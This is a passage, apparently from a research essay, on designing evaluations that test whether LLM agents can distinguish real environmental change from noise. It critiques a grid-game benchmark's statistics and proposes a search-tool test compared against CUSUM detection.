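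However, the agent should stop well before it thinks the target is as likely to be real as simulated. If attacking a real organization is 1,000 times as harmful as abandoning a simulated exercise, the agent should stop once the probability that the target is real exceeds about 0.1%. An agent that starts out 99.9% sure the exercise is simulated would then have enough reason to stop and ask after a single realistic detail.

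### What would a better test look like?

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses a grid game that comes closer to mixing noise with change. The agent has to collect three keys and leave through a door, but it sees only the squares around it. It misreads up to 20% of them, and up to 10% of its moves fail. Conditions shift every 25 steps, and at step 100 the agent's own moves become less reliable, a change similar to a torn gripper pad.

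However, agents are given much of the answer. They read in the instructions that the environment can shift, and their log records both failed moves and environment shifts. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka measured whether agents won, not whether they noticed a change. On the smallest grid, four of the five models won 34–50% of games. Their winning games averaged 23 to 43 steps, so most of those games ended long before step 100.

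They also tested noise and other difficulties one at a time, and found that moderate noise sometimes improved a model's results. But each result comes from only five games. A model that always had a 50% chance of winning would win at most one of its five games about 19% of the time, and at least four about as often, so differences of this size can easily arise by chance.

A test of whether agents can tell change from noise would need individual observations that look the same in both cases. Suppose a search tool returns nothing on 10% of calls when it works properly. In half of the runs, the rate rises permanently to 40% at a random moment. Every empty result looks the same, and the agent isn't told whether the rate has changed. It can switch at any point to a slower tool that always works, and the evaluator counts the switch as an alarm.

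The evaluator could measure how often the agent gives false alarms in the runs without a change and how long it takes to detect the change in the runs with one, then compare it with CUSUM at the same false alarm rate. The numbers here are the same as in the gripper example, so with one false alarm every 1,000 calls on average, CUSUM would take about 15 calls to detect the change. An agent that took 60 calls would be making poor use of the evidence, while one that took five would probably be giving false alarms far more often than once every 1,000 calls.

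Two variations would help to locate the agent's mistakes. In one, the evaluator would show the agent the tool's results even when it doesn't call the tool, so it can't miss the evidence by never looking at it. In the other, the evaluator would copy the run at several points and ask only the copy how likely it is that the tool has changed, because the question could make the original agent suspicious. If the copy answers 95% but the agent keeps using the tool, the agent has understood the evidence and failed to act on it.

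The evaluator should also vary how often changes happen, since people tend to give that frequency too little weight and overreact when changes are rare. Measuring false alarms then requires many more runs than these benchmarks used. If an agent raises one false alarm per 1,000 calls and each run has 100 calls, it would take about 100 runs without a change to observe ten false alarms. Toh and colleagues ran 20 episodes for each model in each condition.
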